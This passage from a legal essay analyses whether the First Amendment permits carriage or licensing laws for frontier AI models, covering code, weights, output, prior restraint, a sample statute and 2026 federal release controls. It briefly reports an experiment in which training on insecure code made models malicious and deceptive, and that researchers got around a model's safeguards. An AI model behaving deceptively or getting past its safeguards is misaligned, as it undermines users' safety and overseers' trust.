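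But a developer that one cloud company turns away can try the others, and one that Apple turns away can still reach iPhone owners through a website. A defender of regulation could fairly reply that few people might use the website. In the cable case, subscribers could use a switch to go back to their antenna and watch a station that cable had dropped. The U.S. Supreme Court found this option inadequate because only 11.7 percent of cable-connected sets had both an antenna and a switch, and only 38 percent of households with the switch had ever used it. If nearly everyone used whichever assistant came with the phone, a rival's website might be no more useful than that switch. The government would have to prove this with figures on what users actually do, because a developer's market share would not be enough.

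### A carriage law and a licensing law

Congress could respond to concentration with a carriage law rather than a licensing law. A carriage law might require any cloud company or app store above a certain size to carry rival AI models on the same terms as its own.

Suppose there are ten frontier models, and a dominant app store carries six and shuts out four that compete with its owner's model. A carriage law would make the store carry all ten. Under a licensing law, an agency might refuse three of the ten, leaving the public with at most seven, and the store could still exclude its rivals.

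| | Carriage law | Licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | A store or cloud company that controls access to users | Every frontier developer, including a newcomer that controls nobody's access |
| Models available in the example | Rises from 6 to 10 in the store | Falls from 10 to 7 overall |
| What officials must judge | Whether the store treats rivals equally | Whether each model is safe enough to release |
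| Harm the government must prove | Stores shut out rivals, and the rivals suffer for it | Released models endanger people |

*Turner* gives the carriage law a possible defence. The cable rules applied regardless of what a station broadcast, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that they caused no "net decrease in the amount of available speech". A carriage law could share both features if it covered all rival models and all large stores. Cloud companies might not even have a serious First Amendment objection, because renting out computers looks similar to the hosting in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). In that case, which Mei describes, law schools had to give military recruiters access to students, and the Court held that hosting the recruiters was not speech by the schools.

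An app store has a stronger objection, because choosing which apps to offer is closer to editing. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's dissent in *Turner* compared the cable rules to requiring every bookstore to reserve a third of its shelves for nonprofit publishers. Four justices took roughly that view in 1994, and four would have struck the rules down in 1997, so even a carefully drafted carriage law could lose.

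*Turner* does little to support the licensing law. Cable operators had to carry other speakers because they controlled a bottleneck, but a developer with a new model is usually trying to get past one. Requiring that developer to get permission does not reduce anyone's control over the bottleneck. It could make concentration worse, since a large company can pay for tests and lawyers more easily than a start-up can. The law's defenders could still invoke *Turner*'s deference to Congress's predictions, but only if the law qualified for intermediate scrutiny on other grounds.

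### Arguments for going further

Trouillard (2024), in *The Myth of Scarcity in the Broadcasting Sector*, offers a way to justify public-service duties without relying on scarcity. She points out that interference and scarcity are different problems. Two people who try to sit on the same bench get in each other's way even if there are plenty of benches, and that calls for a rule about who sits where, not a duty to serve the public. She argues that broadcasters' duties came from the legal advantages that government gave them. Online platforms have such advantages too, including intellectual property and Section 230, the federal law that shields them from liability for much of what their users post. She would make Section 230 protection conditional on public-service duties, supervised by a federal agency.

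White's remarks about the stations' head start give her reading some support, but *Turner* goes against it. The argument would also apply to newspapers. The *Miami Herald* had copyright in its articles, and Florida still could not make it print a reply. An AI developer's copyrights and patents would be an equally weak basis for special duties. Trouillard's bargain at least lets a platform refuse the duties by giving up the protection, whereas under a licensing law a developer could not lawfully release its model without approval.

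Mei reads *Turner* as limiting *Red Lion* to spectrum, no matter how concentrated other media are. Mei says the Court has moved since the 1970s from protecting the circulation of information to protecting editors' control over what they publish. Companies can now, Mei argues, use free-speech law against rules meant to protect children or elections, until that law becomes "a generalized veto on governance itself". Mei wants a new theory that accounts for concentrated power over communication.

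Mei is right about the broadcast standard, but the veto is less general than Mei suggests, because the cable law survived in 1997 and *Moody* left competition law available. Mei opens with examples of the Trump administration punishing speech it disliked, such as barring the Associated Press from press events for refusing to adopt the administration's preferred place name. Those examples make the Court's caution easier to understand, because any power over AI companies that the courts allowed one government would also be available to a later one that disliked what a chatbot said.

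The best case for structural regulation of AI companies does not depend on *Red Lion*. In *Turner* the U.S. Supreme Court called public access to many sources of information "a governmental purpose of the highest order" and said that the government's interest in fair competition is always substantial, even when the companies are speakers. Congress could ban exclusive deals between cloud companies and developers, or require phone companies to let users choose their assistant. The Court accepted in 1997 that antitrust suits were too slow and expensive for small stations, so Congress would not have to rely on such suits alone. The case would be stronger if an assistant built into most phones became the usual way to reach news and other people's work, because its owner could then keep a great deal of speech from its users.

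Such rules would still need the kind of evidence that took years to assemble for cable, and they would have to regulate access, not the assistant's answers. They would also apply to different companies than a safety licence would, since a competition law would restrain a dominant company with a harmless model but let a small newcomer release a dangerous one.

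## What a licensing law must satisfy without the scarcity doctrine

Without *Red Lion*, a licensing law would have to pass the tests that apply to speakers other than broadcasters. A court would ask, in order, whether the law restricts speech, whether it targets a model's output or its capabilities, and whether the licensing procedure has the safeguards that the Supreme Court requires when people need permission to speak.

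### Code

The code that trains and runs a model has the best claim to count as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, but federal export rules required a licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. It also found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, with no firm deadline and no real court review. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, so the ruling isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code does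 when it runs.

### Weights

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that a frontier model's weights work mainly as instructions to a machine. Nobody reads them to learn what the model's developers think. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, a guide for lawmakers who want to restrict dangerous AI, agree and expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but not its weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They read the Ninth Circuit as denying protection to object code, but the panel expressly left that question open.

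An essay in the legal publication Lawfare argues the opposite. It says language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it concedes that this is contestable. Classifying them as pure speech would trigger strict scrutiny.

Releasing model weights could be speech even though nobody can read them. Nobody can read the groove of a vinyl record either, and a ban on selling records would restrict music. But a record stores a song that somebody wrote, whereas weights can produce sentences that nobody has written or thought of. Whether releasing weights is speech may therefore depend on whether those sentences are speech.

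### Output

The law professor Peter Salib argues that a model's output is not protected speech because it has no protected speaker. A chatbot's answer is not the speech of the user who asked the question, just as a human's answer would not be, and it does not express the developer's thoughts. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Tsesis on Algorithmic Models and the Freedom of Speech* (2026), Alexander Tsesis also stresses that language models lack a human speaker's intentions. Salib allows that outputs may still receive weaker protection, like that which applies when government regulates listening or loudspeakers.

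Cass Sunstein, in *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, argues from the rights of the audience. Even if a model has no rights, its readers and listeners do, and a law against chatbots that criticise the president would violate those rights. The Supreme Court protected an audience's rights in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), when it struck down a law that made Americans ask in writing before the Post Office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

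Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, goes further and argues that the First Amendment protects AI output outright, based on the right to receive information and on editorial control. *Moody* recognised editorial control in social media feeds, and Barthold finds it in a developer's choice of training data, objectives and guardrails. This second argument is strong when a developer wants its chatbot to be polite or sceptical, but weak for the abilities that worry a safety agency, because a developer whose model turns out to be good at breaking into networks has not usually chosen that ability as a form of expression.

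Salib's argument is strong against a developer that claims a model's words as its own, but it does not rule out claims based on users' rights. At a September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, rejected both extremes. Iorio said that some of what developers do is expressive, and that the largest danger is officials trying to control which information and viewpoints reach people.

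Courts have said little so far about whether a chatbot's output is speech. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of the company's chatbots, killed himself in 2024. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case continue and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

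The same dispute has come up in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. No appeals court appears to have decided whether a chatbot's output is speech. Even a win for these plaintiffs would do little to support a licensing law, because they want damages for past harm, not a ban on release.

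### What a model says and what it can do

Suppose an agency refuses to license one model because it can break into a hospital's computers without human help, and another because it tells users that the president's tariffs are failing. A court would almost certainly strike down the second refusal because it punishes a viewpoint. The first refusal concerns what the model does, and older software cases suggest that a court would apply intermediate scrutiny to it.

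The best known of them is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law targeted what the program did to DVDs rather than the information it conveyed to other programmers. Mark and Scher list later cases that came out the same way. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied to a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. It upheld the law under intermediate scrutiny because Congress's aim of stopping China from collecting Americans' data was unrelated to content.

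Refusing a licence over weapons risks is harder to defend, because testers judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon by reading and grading its answers. The agency is therefore refusing the licence because of what the text says. Mark and Scher accept that a court might call this content-based and apply strict scrutiny. They think the law could survive under *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let Congress forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. But the ban in *Holder* covered only help given to particular foreign groups and left people free to say the same things independently, whereas refusing to license a model keeps it from the general public.

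Strict scrutiny would also require the government to explain why no less restrictive measure would work. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if the filter fails. Tech Brew points out that once the weights are public, anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Refusing a license outright is therefore easier to justify for publishing weights than for offering a chatbot on a website. The government would still have a good deal to prove, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models.

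Safety conditions can also affect speech by accident. Mark and Scher cite an experiment in which training models to write insecure code sometimes made them malicious and deceptive in conversations unrelated to code, and they note that safety training can worsen a model's political bias. A law can reduce this problem by setting the result a model must achieve and leaving the method to the developer. It should not dictate the model's values. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set those values would raise First Amendment problems.

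### Asking permission to speak

A licence is a prior restraint if it stops protected speech until an official approves. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Baltimore cinema owner was convicted of showing a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that the film would have passed. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the procedure was unfair to exhibitors. The Court held that a censor must decide quickly, that a court must promptly review any refusal, and that the censor must prove the film is unprotected. Other cases, including *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), about a civil rights march, require clear licensing criteria.

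Mark and Scher conclude that courts would probably allow a licensing law with these four safeguards, even if models are speech. They distinguish licensing from an order blocking a particular publication, which is much harder to defend. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wanted proof that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

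Their conclusion is flawed because a fair procedure does not by itself justify refusing a licence. Maryland's censors could ban a film only if the First Amendment did not protect it, and the safeguards existed to make sure they got that right. If a model's output is protected, an agency that refuses a licence promptly, with clear criteria and full court review, has still banned protected speech. The refusal would also have to pass strict or intermediate scrutiny, and a judge might demand proof closer to what Stewart required.

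In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime for them. This is prudent, since a law with those protections would not fail simply because a court later decided that weights are speech. The most serious objection is that the protections could favor publication in doubtful cases, when a mistake would be permanent. A film that slips past a censor can be withdrawn from cinemas, but nobody can recall published weights. If developers may publish whenever an agency misses its deadline, a clerical delay could release a dangerous model. *Freedman* allows a short, fixed delay while a judge considers the case, so a careful drafter can reduce this risk without giving up the deadline.

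### A short licensing statute

Suppose Congress passed a law with these four clauses.

| Clause | Text |
|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | Nobody may release a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations without a licence. |
| 2. Tests | The agency must grant a licence unless, in tests published in advance, the model (a) breaks into defended computer networks without human help or (b) enables people without scientific training to plan a working biological weapon. |
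| 3. Deadline | The agency must decide within 30 days. A judge may extend this once, by 15 days. If the time runs out, the developer may release the model. |
| 4. Appeal | A developer may appeal a refusal to a federal court, which must rule within 30 days. The agency must prove that the model failed a test. |

The law does not restrict source code or research papers, which avoids the clearest conflict with *Bernstein* and *Junger*. It still restricts weights and output, so its drafters should assume the First Amendment applies.

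Clause 1 applies regardless of a model's output. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token (a piece of text) in the training data. A model with 2 trillion weights and 100 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10¹²) × 10¹⁴ = 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations, so it would need a licence. The same model trained on half the text would need 0.6 × 10²⁷ operations and would be exempt. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so the clause would delay some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Intermediate scrutiny allows a looser fit between a law and its purpose than strict scrutiny does.

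The hacking test in clause 2 concerns function, but the weapons test comes close to regulating content. Congress should therefore state that if a court strikes down one test, the other remains in force. The law covers release and not training because clause 2 relies on tests, and nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A licence to train would have to rest on a prediction.

Clauses 3 and 4 supply the deadline, the court review and the burden of proof. A refused developer would have a court's answer within 75 days if it appealed at once. But the developer has to start the case, whereas *Freedman* required the censor to do so. In 1990 three justices thought a city licensing adult businesses did not have to go to court first, partly because it was not judging the content of particular works. An agency that grades a model's answers has a weaker claim to that exception, so it would be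 safer to make the agency file the case.

Clause 2 would fail if it instead let the agency refuse a licence because release "would not serve the public interest", the FCC's standard for broadcasters. The ordinance in *Shuttlesworth* let Birmingham refuse a parade permit for reasons such as public welfare, decency, good order or convenience, and the Supreme Court held that this gave officials too much power over speech. Under the public-interest standard, the agency could give the same reason for refusing the model that hacks hospitals and the model whose output criticises tariffs.

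The new clause would also make the appeal in clause 4 nearly useless, because a judge would have no test result to check. Calling the law content-neutral would not solve this problem. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court excused a content-neutral permit rule for park events from *Freedman*'s procedures, but it still required standards definite enough to guide officials and let a court review their decisions. The scarcity doctrine allows the vaguer standard for broadcasters.

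### Federal control of releases in 2026

No federal statute like this exists, but officials delayed or blocked several models in 2026. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, directed agencies to design a voluntary review. A classified test of hacking ability would determine which models were "covered frontier models", and developers could give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in its section on this review authorised mandatory licensing.

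Ten days later the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and that Anthropic shut the models off for everyone. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards.

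The government did not publish the directive. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. Such letters are fairly common for chips going to China, but no earlier one was as broad as this.

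Commerce ended the directive on 30 June, after 18 days (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In a letter quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cybersecurity News, 2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required". Anthropic then began gradually bringing back Fable 5 and said that Mythos 5 was cleared for American organisations.

OpenAI also released its next model, GPT-5.6, in stages, starting with a small group of partners on 26 June. It said it did this at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes that announcement and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. It argues that the Anthropic ban implicitly threatened every other developer and made the review voluntary in name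 only.

"Licensing" is close to a literal description of what happened to Anthropic, at least for foreign users, since Lutnick's own letter says that a licence had been required. The think tank slightly overstates its case when it also says that the ban contradicted the June order, because the order said only that one of its own sections did not authorise licensing, and it left other legal powers alone. For OpenAI, the evidence shows that the company complied with a request two weeks after the government had acted against its competitor.

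Calling a review voluntary would not protect it in court if officials threatened companies into taking part. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission "advised" distributors that certain books were objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The Supreme Court treated this as censorship without the necessary safeguards. A developer making the same argument would have to prove that officials threatened it.

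The review itself remains secret. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reported in August that the framework was complete. The White House had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Tech Brew reports that the framework covers only closed models, although a check before release matters most for models with public weights. Neither the framework nor the June directive gives developers the published criteria found in clause 2 of the model statute.

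Lawsuits have begun, but no court appears to have ruled on whether these controls violate the First Amendment. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reported on 24 June that the government faced a suit over the restriction on foreign access. Commerce lifted the restriction six days later. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain the framework, but that suit seeks information and does not raise a speech claim.

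Anthropic did win a separate case against the Department of War, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk in February. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026) says the late-August decision shows what goes wrong when officials make flimsy security allegations against a business and attack it on social media. A challenger to the June ban could have pointed to similar evidence. Lawfare noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had publicly celebrated the ban.

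A court might have decided such a case without reaching the First Amendment. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog gives reason to doubt that letting a foreigner use Fable counts as an export, because the user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never sees the weights or source code. Judges usually prefer to decide that kind of question first, and if Commerce had misread its own rules, they would not have needed to decide whether a model is speech.
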